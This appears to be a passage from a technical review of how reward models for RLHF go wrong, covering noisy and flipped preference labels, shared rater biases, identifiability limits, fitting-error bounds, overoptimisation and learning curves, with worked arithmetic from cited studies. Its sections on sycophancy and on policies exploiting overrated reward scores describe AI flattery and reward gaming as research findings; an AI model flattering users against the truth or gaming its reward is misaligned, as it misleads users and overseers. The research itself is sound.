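A model can check hundreds of thousands of labels, far more than the hundreds that experts can. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 choose again between the two replies in each pair of a training set drawn from HH-RLHF, four times per pair. Where GPT-4 gave a clear verdict, it agreed with the original label in 51,714 cases and disagreed in 20,938, or 29%. The repeats show how consistent GPT-4 is, but they are little evidence that it is right. The prompt always listed the originally chosen reply first, so any bias for or against the first reply affected all four verdicts.

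*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher figure for HH-RLHF. Cleanlab, a program that flags labels when a classifier's predictions contradict them, flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 39%. It flagged 48% of a dataset based on Reddit comments, but only 4% of HelpSteer and 6% of UltraFeedback.

The 39% is probably not the share of comparisons that raters got wrong. Pan and colleagues train their models to judge one reply at a time, and the 321,600 samples appear to be the two halves of 160,800 comparisons. A bad reply that beat a worse one is labelled positive, and a classifier that sees only the bad reply may well reject that label even though the rater chose correctly. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain ratings of individual replies, so they largely avoid this problem. The large gap between the datasets may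 therefore come more from the form of the labels than from how careful the raters were.

A model that does see both replies still makes its own mistakes. If labels are wrong at rate ε and the model is independently wrong at rate e, the two conflict on a share ε + e − 2εe of pairs. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary reward model agreed with 68% of held-out labels from HH-RLHF and conflicted with 32%. A label error rate of 5% and a model error rate of 30% would produce exactly this conflict rate, as would 30% and 5%, or 20% and 20%. We can't separate the raters' mistakes from the model's using the conflict rate alone, so estimates based on it mix rater error with fitting error. This matters in practice because some training losses correct for flipped labels only if the developer supplies a flip rate.

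A model that checks the same labels it was trained on may have learned their mistakes, in which case it will mark them as correct. *Two Minds Better Than One* tries to avoid this by having two reward models choose training data for each other. When 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF were deliberately flipped, this method gave 74.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, compared with 67.6% for one model that filtered its own data and 64.4% with no filtering.

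If most flagged labels were wrong, reversing them should improve the resulting policy. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets and scored the resulting policies with a separate reward model. One method flagged a label when most of six reward models disagreed with it. Removing the flagged pairs raised the average score on all four datasets. Reversing their labels instead lowered it on three, including the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, where it fell from 6.3 to 3.2. Reversing the labels that GPT-4o disagreed with lowered the score on all four.

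Yeh and Li found that many of the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2 had prompts too vague for any reply to be very good, and that some of the flagged labels were correct. The exception was HH-RLHF, where reversing the committee's flagged labels raised the score from 6.0 to 7.0. That dataset probably does contain a fair number of reversed labels, but nobody can tell how many, because counting the false alarms would require correct labels to compare against.

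Human guidance seems to reduce random labelling mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a language model agrees with verified human labels more often when it works under human guidance than when it works alone. It also notes that some preferences remain ill-defined even with careful checking.

### What flips do to a reward model's accuracy

Researchers who flip labels on purpose know how much noise they have added. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, and the group calls the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

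Measuring accuracy as a share of its peak makes the loss look small. Guessing is right half the time, so a model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it even if it learned nothing. If it kept 90%, its accuracy would be 63%, and it would have lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The lowest result was 79%, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. A model that kept 79% of a 70% peak would be only about 5 points better than guessing.

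Shen and colleagues also found that the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels, as the arithmetic implies. This happened faster for HH-RLHF than for some other datasets, which they take as a sign that its labels were noisier to begin with. Flips compound with existing mistakes, so if 20% of the labels are already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels leaves 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the margin over an even split that error-free labels would give.

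*Two Minds Better Than One* reports larger losses in some cases. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary reward models, built on a 3-billion-parameter language model, after the experimenters flipped different shares of the training labels.

| Training data | Test data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
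| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

Flipping 20% of the labels did the most damage on Skywork-Reward, the most carefully curated of the three training sets. Accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with less than 2 for HH-RLHF. Skywork-Reward had more accuracy to lose, and the HH-RLHF labels were presumably far from clean to begin with. Still, a 14-point loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that random flips barely affect reward models. Noise that would average out in theory can evidently do serious damage at the dataset sizes people use.

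Accuracy on held-out pairs also does not show whether a reward model's mistakes fall among the outputs it scores highest, where they do the most harm. Measuring how flips affect the final policy therefore requires a separate test, such as the one in AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback that adds random flips to its labels.

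## Mistakes that raters share, and how a bias is traced to them

Collecting more labels does not correct a mistake that most raters make. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Linda problem from psychology. Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

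Suppose 80% of raters prefer an answer that makes this mistake to one that avoids it. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly will score the mistaken answer 1.39 higher. The standard error of the 80% is 4 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.4 with 10,000, so extra labels only make the wrong ranking more certain. At β = 0.1, the penalised optimum multiplies the ratio of the mistaken answer's probability to the other's by about a million. Because r̂ equals h, the reward model adds no error, and the whole error is h − q.

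Checking whether raters agree does not reveal the problem either. Two of these raters would agree 68% of the time. If 95% of raters made the mistake, agreement would rise to about 90%, and the data would look unusually good.

Shared mistakes can also come from working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stress or distress may change what raters reward. Most of the public evidence on strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers. If the effects of stress are independent and centred on a stable preference, they average out. If stressful conditions persist and push judgments in one direction, averaging does not remove the effect, even when each rater judges independently. Correlation between raters is a separate problem because it makes the labels less informative.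 With a correlation of 0.1 between any two raters, 100 labels on a pair of answers are worth about 9 independent ones, and no number of labels is worth more than 10.

*BA-DPO* shows how much training can magnify a shared bias. The experimenters signed each answer with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who favoured certain names by about 1.0 in log-odds on average. An annotator with that average bias picks the favoured name 73% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. The starting policy used favoured and other names about equally often. After ordinary preference training, it used a favoured name 96% of the time.

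### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes it worse. They begin with a prompt in which the user says something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Write p for the share of the starting policy's answers that agree; λ is 1/β, as before. At the penalised optimum, that share changes by

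p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(λr̂) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. Sycophancy grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 if the starting policy agrees half the time and about 0.01 if it agrees 1% of the time, so a policy that rarely accepts the false claim changes less unless the scores differ greatly.

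When optimisation is weak, exp(λr̂) is close to 1 + λr̂, so sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

Whether labels produce such scores depends only on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Let B be the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer, averaged over these mixed pairs when they are drawn from the starting policy. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and the labels are unlimited, agreeing answers score higher on average if and only if B is positive, meaning that raters favour agreement on average in log-odds.

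B can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. Suppose they pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is exceptionally clear. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so B is −0.09. The strong preference for the clear correction outweighs the nine slight preferences for agreement, and weak optimisation reduces sycophancy.

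Strong optimisation can move the share of agreeing answers in the opposite direction from weak optimisation, because m₁ depends heavily on the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 0, 95% of agreeing answers score −0.5, and the other 5% score 3 because they are especially charming. The average agreeing answer scores −0.33, so B is negative. If the starting policy agrees half the time, the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, to 49%, at β = 2. With stronger optimisation, it rises to 61% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 0.5. Stiennon's team used β values between 0.05 and 0.10 in its summarisation runs. Reward models differ in the scale of their scores, but a developer should not assume that the simple condition for weak optimisation applies.

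Shapira and colleagues also consider the case where the Bradley–Terry model describes raters imperfectly. If all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities are wrong by ε on average, agreeing answers still score higher whenever B exceeds ε/[δ(1 − δ)]. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, that threshold is 0.22, which is the value of B when raters pick the agreeing answer about 56% of the time in every mixed pair.

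Because the analysis assumes unlimited labels, any sycophancy it predicts from a positive B comes from the raters, apart from that imperfect description. The experiments are less clear about whether the raters are the source. Shapira's team took factual questions to which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the team then ran best-of-n with a different starting model, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

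This confirms the link from scores to behaviour, but not the link from labels to scores. The experimenters did not have raters compare the responses, so they could not calculate B. Some of the tilt could be fitting error in the public reward models, for example if a model could not identify the right answer and scored both kinds of response on tone.

It is also uncertain why raters would favour agreement. They may like a supportive reply even when they do not share the user's belief, or they may share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person is the most likely to hold the mistaken belief. To test this, it would be enough to have the prompt's author and someone else label the same answers.

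### Wrong beliefs about what the system can do

Raters can want the right outcome and still choose wrongly because they misjudge the system they are training. For example, a rater might compare two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff and a long one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly. A rater who wrongly assumes that it will may choose the cliff road, and so train the car to take a route where it could drive off the edge.

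Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, bound the harm from such beliefs. They define the ideal beliefs as those that would lead raters to choose the labels that produce the best policy obtainable from a given set of comparisons. Suppose a rater's estimate of the long-run value of one action in one situation differs from the ideal by δ. Then

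loss in expected return ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 100δ, which covers the worst case, where the system encounters the misjudged situation at every step. If it encounters the situation at most once, the same proof gives a loss of at most δ. When a rater holds several wrong beliefs, the largest δ is used.

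The theorem assumes that raters compare single steps and make no random mistakes. It also assumes that the policy stores a separate choice for every situation and matches every preference. It doesn't cover language models, which use the same parameters for all situations, so a wrong label for one situation can change behaviour in others.

Dandekar's team tested the idea on a small grid with cliffs, varying how often a simulated agent moved at random. When the agent never moved at random, its average return was 7.92 if the simulated labeller knew this and 1.71 if the labeller assumed 30% of moves were random. When half its moves were random, the return was −7.36 if the labeller knew this and −8.45 if the labeller assumed none were. Accurate beliefs usually gave the highest return, but when 10% of moves were random, a labeller who assumed none were produced a return of 3.11, against 1.47 for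 one who assumed the true figure.

They also showed that people's beliefs affect their labels. Participants compared pairs of videos in which a car drove either faster or more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well and another watched it crash. The group that saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than the group that saw it drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video beforehand. The analysis used 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident in. Since everyone on a labelling project usually gets the same introduction to the system, a misleading one could give them all the same wrong belief.

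### Why comparisons cannot separate a mistake from a value

In both cases, an outsider can say that the raters were wrong because the outsider knows the facts, which the comparisons do not contain.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the most general version of the argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour if one chooses the right planner. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer may value length and choose well, dislike length and choose as badly as possible, or care about nothing and pick long answers by habit. All three explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels cannot distinguish between them.

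Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. Each of the three needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, while a realistic account of human biases is long. Turning the correct explanation into its exact opposite takes just two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. The argument depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity, and the claim that the realistic account is complex is a conjecture. But it is hard to see how anyone could tell a reward from its negative by simplicity alone.

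Nobody believes that raters deliberately choose the worse answer, so one can dismiss the extreme cases. The difficulty that remains for reward models is milder and harder to dismiss. *BA-DPO* gives each annotator a bias towards some attribute, such as length, which adds to the true reward. It proves that the votes determine how the annotators' biases differ from each other, provided that enough of them judged the same comparisons, but do not determine the average bias. For example, these two explanations predict identical votes:

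| | True value of length | Bias of rater 1 | Bias of rater 2 | Bias of rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length is worthless | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Length is worth 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Suppose three raters score an answer 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 higher for being longer. If the extra length has no value, they share a bias of 0.5 on average. If it is worth 0.5, they have no shared bias. The raters disagree by the same amount in both cases, so their disagreement is evidence about their individual biases but not about the shared bias, which is the part that becomes rater error.

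Watching what people do has the same limitation. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose the user notices 80% of successes and mistakes 10% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will seem to succeed 45% of the time. The user will act exactly like an unbiased user whose option does succeed 45% of the time, so nobody can tell from their choices which user is biased.

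An observer can sometimes tell a biased user from an unbiased one by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user abandons the option, while one with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures will distinguish the two, given suitable starting beliefs. The test does not work on a user who only overlooks some successes, because that user sees every failure correctly. An experimenter therefore needs some idea of what kind of bias to look for.

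Detecting rater error requires a standard outside the comparisons themselves, and checkable facts are the cleanest. Horter's team used questions with known answers to build preference data in which biased answers beat correct ones three times out of four, then had a language model estimate which labels reflected a bias. On the larger of their two datasets, they also needed 20 annotated examples of each type of bias, because the model's judgments were sometimes consistently reversed. Without those examples, a correction based on its estimates would have given more weight to some of the biased labels.

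Expert raters and extra time help only if they remove the specific mistake that raters are making. A doctor will catch a medical error that a layperson misses, but may still favor an answer because it sounds confident. On contested moral questions, there may be no correct answer to check ratings against. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form an opinion on the spot when asked. If so, the designers have to decide what counts as a correct label before anyone can measure an error.

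### What modest assumptions recover

The strongest reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that nobody needs to infer values without assumptions. Researchers know a good deal about how people choose, and a slightly wrong model of raters may lead to only slightly wrong rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a version of this for rewards inferred from demonstrations:

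expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence

The KL divergence here compares how people actually behave with how the model assumes they behave, averaged over the situations they encounter. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. The main assumption, called log-concavity, roughly means that a person who already prefers an option never switches away from it when it becomes more rewarding. Many ordinary biases satisfy this assumption, although Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate it.

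Suppose that, in a single comparison, length is worthless but raters favour the longer answer by 1.0 in log-odds, and the developer assumes they are unbiased. The developer then infers a value of 1.0 for length, so the squared error is 1. The KL divergence is 0.11, and c is about 0.105 if the value of length lies between 0 and 1, so the bound on the squared error is 2.1. For small biases, the KL divergence shrinks with the square of the bias, so the error in the reward shrinks at least in proportion to the bias, which makes better models of raters worth having.

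But a developer can't use the bound to work out how large the error is, because calculating the KL divergence requires knowing how people would behave under the true reward, which the developer is trying to find. Hong's team also assumes that the true reward would be identifiable if the model of people were correct. They show that without log-concavity, tiny biases on exactly the actions in the dataset can lead to very large errors. They consider this unlikely in practice, which seems right for human biases, since these don't depend on which examples a developer collected.

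*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes learning people's biases from tasks where what they want is known, then using those biases to infer what they want in other tasks. For reward models, this would mean measuring raters' mistakes on questions with known answers and correcting their labels on the rest. This works to the extent that raters make the same mistakes on both sets of questions. That is plausible for a liking for long answers, but less so for deference to a confident tone, which probably misleads people most when they cannot check the claim.

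*BA-DPO* assumes by default that training should leave an attribute as common as it was in the starting policy's outputs. With this assumption, it removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured names, and about half of the lengthening that ordinary training caused with real annotators. Few people would dispute the assumption for names, but it is more doubtful for length, since some longer answers are presumably better and we cannot tell from the votes how many.

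### Tracing a bias with matched pairs

Finding out whether a reward model's bias came from its raters is easier than finding out whether the raters were right. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people and reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness.

To make each pair, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both answers had been rewritten, the marks of rewriting were not a second difference between them. They made 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. They then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same data from the Skywork-Reward collection.

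The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of this conflict comes from noise in the human votes. If each judge has a 75% chance of picking the answer that most people would prefer, a majority of three judges will be wrong 16% of the time, so even a perfect model's choices would conflict with the majority that often. The remainder is substantial and differs greatly between features.

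For lists, the reward models conflicted with people in only about 15% of pairs. The models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it at a similar rate. For jargon and vagueness, the models conflicted with people in more than 50% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. For sycophancy, the models scored the sycophantic answer higher about as often as people chose it, but they often did so in different pairs, and conflicted with people in about 41% of them overall.

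Bharadwaj and colleagues then searched 2,500 of the training comparisons for the same features. When only one answer contained a list, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people judging the matched pairs and +0.36 for the reward models.

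The reward models' preference for lists seems to come from the raters. The training labels favoured lists, and people still favoured them when nothing else differed between the answers. This preference is a rater error only if lists do not make those answers better, in which case a reward model that fitted the raters perfectly would reproduce it. The matched pairs compare the model's reward r̂ with the raters' judgement h but do not measure true quality q, so whether a feature counts as a bias has to be decided some other way.

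The reward models' bias towards jargon doesn't seem to come from the raters. People tended to reject jargon in the matched pairs, yet the reward models scored it highly and the training labels slightly favoured it. This is probably because technical language often accompanies real expertise in ordinary answers, so when raters chose answers for their expertise, the models learned to reward the jargon. This error is part of r̂ − h. It is fitting error if the training data include answers with jargon and no expertise, and extrapolation error if they don't. Someone who looked only at the labels would have blamed the raters.

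Differences between raters are another possible explanation, because the people who judged the matched pairs did not supply the training labels, and h can vary from rater to rater. A reward model may also have some biases before it is trained on comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, even after controlling for the source and quantity of preference data. These differences cannot come from the raters, so they also count towards r̂ − h.

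The measurements do not quite establish that reward models magnify small imbalances in their data, which is how Bharadwaj's team interprets the larger correlation for these models. A reward model always chooses the answer with the higher score, even if the difference is tiny. A model that learned exactly the 54.4% preference for jargon would score the answer with more jargon only 0.18 higher, but would choose it in every pair where nothing else differed. How often a model chooses a feature therefore shows the direction of a bias much better than its size. Comparing the score gap with the log-odds of human choices would be a fairer test of magnification.

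In the same experiments, language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If a developer uses such a judge to supply the training labels, its bias toward sycophantic answers becomes part of h and counts as rater error instead of a discrepancy between model and raters.

### Finding biases that nobody thought to test

Matched pairs can test only the features that an experimenter thinks of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., September 2026) trained a language model to propose features. The model reads two answers that a reward model has scored and suggests, in plain words, why one scored higher. A second language model then adds the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers used the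 test results to train the first model further.

On one reward model, 48.4% of the best explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o. If each rewrite moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass. The explainer clearly does better than chance, but more than half of its plausible explanations are wrong, so an explanation of a reward model's score needs to be tested before it is trusted.

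He's team examined 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and identified six behaviours that seemed to raise scores without improving the answers. The behaviours were padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details back, mentioning loosely related topics, sounding decisive, and adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty. Some differences are very small, and one example of decisiveness only changes "can expect" to "should expect".

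They then trained three reward models on new pairs in which the worse answer showed one of these behaviours. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the six behaviours. If ordinary labels can remove much of a bias, raters in general probably don't share it, although the new labels may have come from more careful raters.

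He and colleagues did not ask people to judge the rewritten answers, so their results cannot show which of the six behaviours raters also reward. Collecting three human judgments on each rewritten pair, as Bharadwaj's team did, would help considerably in distinguishing the biases that the reward model learned from its raters from those that arose without them.

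## Error from fitting a model to limited data

Fitting error can arise even when the raters are right and the policy writes only the kinds of answer they compared, because the reward model learns to score all answers from a limited number of comparisons.

Some of this error comes from chance patterns in the data. Suppose 1,000 features, such as opening with a particular word, have no bearing on quality, and each appears in only one of the two answers in 100 comparisons. By luck alone, about 28 of them will appear in the winning answer at least 60 times, and a model with too little other evidence will reward them. With 1,000 comparisons per feature, a winning share of 60% or more would almost never arise by chance.

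More data won't help if the model is too small to represent the raters' standard. A model that can measure length but can't check a calculation will use length as a stand-in for correctness. Training it on more comparisons will only give a more precise estimate of how much weight to put on length.

### How the error shrinks with more comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the standard bound for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of d features:

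r̂(x, y) = θ̂ · φ(x, y)

The features φ(x, y) are numbers describing the prompt and the answer, such as those a language model passes to its final layer, and θ̂ is the list of fitted weights. The bound assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with some weights θ*, which therefore define the rater target h. If the data cover every direction in the space of features, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

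‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)]

Here n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. Each comparison gives a d × d matrix, the difference between the two answers' features times its own transpose, and Σ is the average of these matrices. The error in the weights, measured with Σ, is the root-mean-square error in the model's score gaps over the comparisons in the data.

Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons, and a model with twice as many features needs about twice as many for the same bound. The confidence level hardly matters, since 99% confidence adds only 4.6 to d, which may be in the thousands. The remaining symbol, γ, is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest score the model may give. It is 0.20 if scores stay between −1 and 1, and 0.045 if they stay between −3 and 3. When one answer is far better, nearly every rater picks it, so each label gives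 little information about the exact size of the gap.

The bound is too loose to give a usable figure. A model with 8 billion parameters commonly has 4,096 features, and the summarisation dataset has 64,832 comparisons. With those numbers and scores between −3 and 3, the right-hand side is about 5.6C, while no gap can exceed 6. The features of sensible answers probably vary along far fewer than 4,096 directions, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. Developers also usually train the features along with the weights, which the bound does not allow for.

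The bound allows more error in the weights on features that rarely differ between the two answers. Suppose the answers differ in politeness in every comparison, but only one comparison in a hundred pairs an answer that cites a source with one that doesn't, and the two features are unrelated. The bound then allows ten times as much error in the weight on citations as in the weight on politeness. If the answers never differed in citations, the data would not limit that weight at all, and the error would count as extrapolation error.

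This unevenness matters because the policy is trained to produce outputs with high scores. Suppose a mediocre answer appears in only one comparison and wins it by chance. The likelihood keeps rising as the answer's score rises, so the best fit gives it the highest score the model allows. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible outputs in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. In the same problem, if the rule for choosing marks down poorly measured outputs, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

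### Why the top-scoring answer is usually overrated

Choosing the highest score favours overrated answers even when the data cover every candidate equally well. Suppose the candidates in best-of-3 are answer A, with h = 0.6, and answers B and C, both with h = 0.5. The reward model's error on each is independently +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, so it does not overrate any of them on average.

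There are eight equally likely combinations of errors. In four of them, A scores 0.8 and wins. In another three, A scores 0.4 and loses to B or C, at least one of which scores 0.7. The model underrates the answer it chooses only in the remaining combination, where all three errors are negative. On average, the chosen answer scores 0.71 and has an h of 0.56, so the model overrates it by 0.15.

The more candidates a reward model chooses from, the more it overrates its choice on average. If the candidates are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, it overrates its choice by an average of 1.0 standard deviation of the errors with 4 candidates, 1.8 with 16 and 2.3 with 64.

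Fitting error can lower the policy's quality, not just leave it below the score, if the model's errors are larger on some kinds of answer than on others. Suppose 90% of answers are in a common style, with quality h = 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The other 10% are in a style that the raters compared less often, with h = −0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. Errors average zero in both styles. The average h of a single draw is −0.05. Best-of-100 picks the rarer style about two times in three, because its scores vary more, and average h falls to −0.33. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without shared rater mistakes or unfamiliar kinds of answer.

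In principle, a reward model can avoid overrating the answers it selects. If each score were the expected value of h given the comparisons, the selected answer's score would be right on average, a fact that Aouad and colleagues use in one of their proofs. Such a model would pull poorly measured scores towards the average, but it would still sometimes select the wrong answer.

On typical pairs, an ordinary reward model's predicted probabilities can closely match raters' choices. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a very good match for models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, but accuracy dropped when both answers had high scores. They suggest this happens because good answers are harder to tell apart, the data contain few of them, and their scores are close together. The model is therefore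 least reliable when comparing the high-scoring answers that optimisation favours.

### Learning curves

The simplest way to measure fitting error is to train reward models on increasing amounts of data and see how well they predict held-out labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At these rates, going from the smallest dataset to the largest adds about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11. Gaining 5 points from data alone would take about 23 times as many comparisons.

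These figures don't show how much fitting error remained, because held-out labels contain random mistakes and differences of taste. Even a model that matched h perfectly would disagree with many of them. In the same project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single person.

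Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both dataset size and model size, for models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The trends were more regular when they trained on helpfulness or harmlessness separately than on a mixture of the two.

In a much larger experiment, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025, *WorldPM*) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. When the preferred answer was longer, accuracy on held-out pairs reached 82% very early in training and then stayed about the same. When it was shorter, accuracy began at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The models apparently learned first that longer answers usually win, and then learned the exceptions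 over the rest of training.

Length influenced the models' choices less as data and model size grew, but their choices still correlated with length more than the votes did. As with the matched pairs, some of this excess may arise only because a model's choices aren't random. The downward trend is better evidence of fitting error. The voters and the kind of answer stayed the same, so the extra reliance on length in smaller models and those trained on less data came from fitting.

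Wang and colleagues also tested the models on data from other sources, where the results also depend on extrapolation. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent replies that miss the point, the loss fell steadily for every model size as the training data grew. On six tests with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six with more data while the smallest model improved on none, so more data evidently could not make up for a model that was too small.

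More data did not make the models better at predicting the preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. Wang's team suspects that style is the reason, because their models came to rely less on length and formatting, which some of these judges favour. If so, StackExchange voters and these judges prefer different things. Training on more StackExchange votes brings a model closer to what those voters prefer, but may not bring it closer to what other people prefer.

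A flat learning curve can also come from the labels. In an experiment with an early version of the *Skywork-Reward-V2* data, adding another 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve on the initial reward model. Adding curated comparisons kept raising the score, and a model trained on about 290,000 of them, or 1.8% of the full set, beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Someone who saw only the curve for the uncurated data might have concluded that fitting error was already negligible.

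Developers want a better policy, which a reward model's accuracy measures only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues measured the policy directly in their gold-model experiment, which excludes rater error. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score at any value of n.

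The peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. It treats the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proves that

gain ≤ σ · √[2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))]

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy cannot expect to do better than the best relevant answer among those 2M. If every answer is relevant to the prompt and the policy may use unlimited KL divergence, this limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

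The close fit to the data is a little surprising, because a real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones, which the theory rules out. The experiment also does not clearly distinguish this formula from some others. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and log M explained 99.0%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

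When the team replaced the gold model's noise-free labels with labels sampled from a Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of the labels changed, but the peak still grew at about the same slow rate. The formula fitted slightly less well, and the team suspects that averaging out the noise takes more data.

These curves isolate fitting error better than most, because the same model wrote the answers in the training data and the candidates in the test. But the team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from training on more kinds of question, which reduces extrapolation error.

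### Training one reward model on each half of the data

Bai and colleagues looked for fitting error during policy training without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half at random and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored its answers with both reward models.

The two models agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model scored the policy higher on average than the second did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

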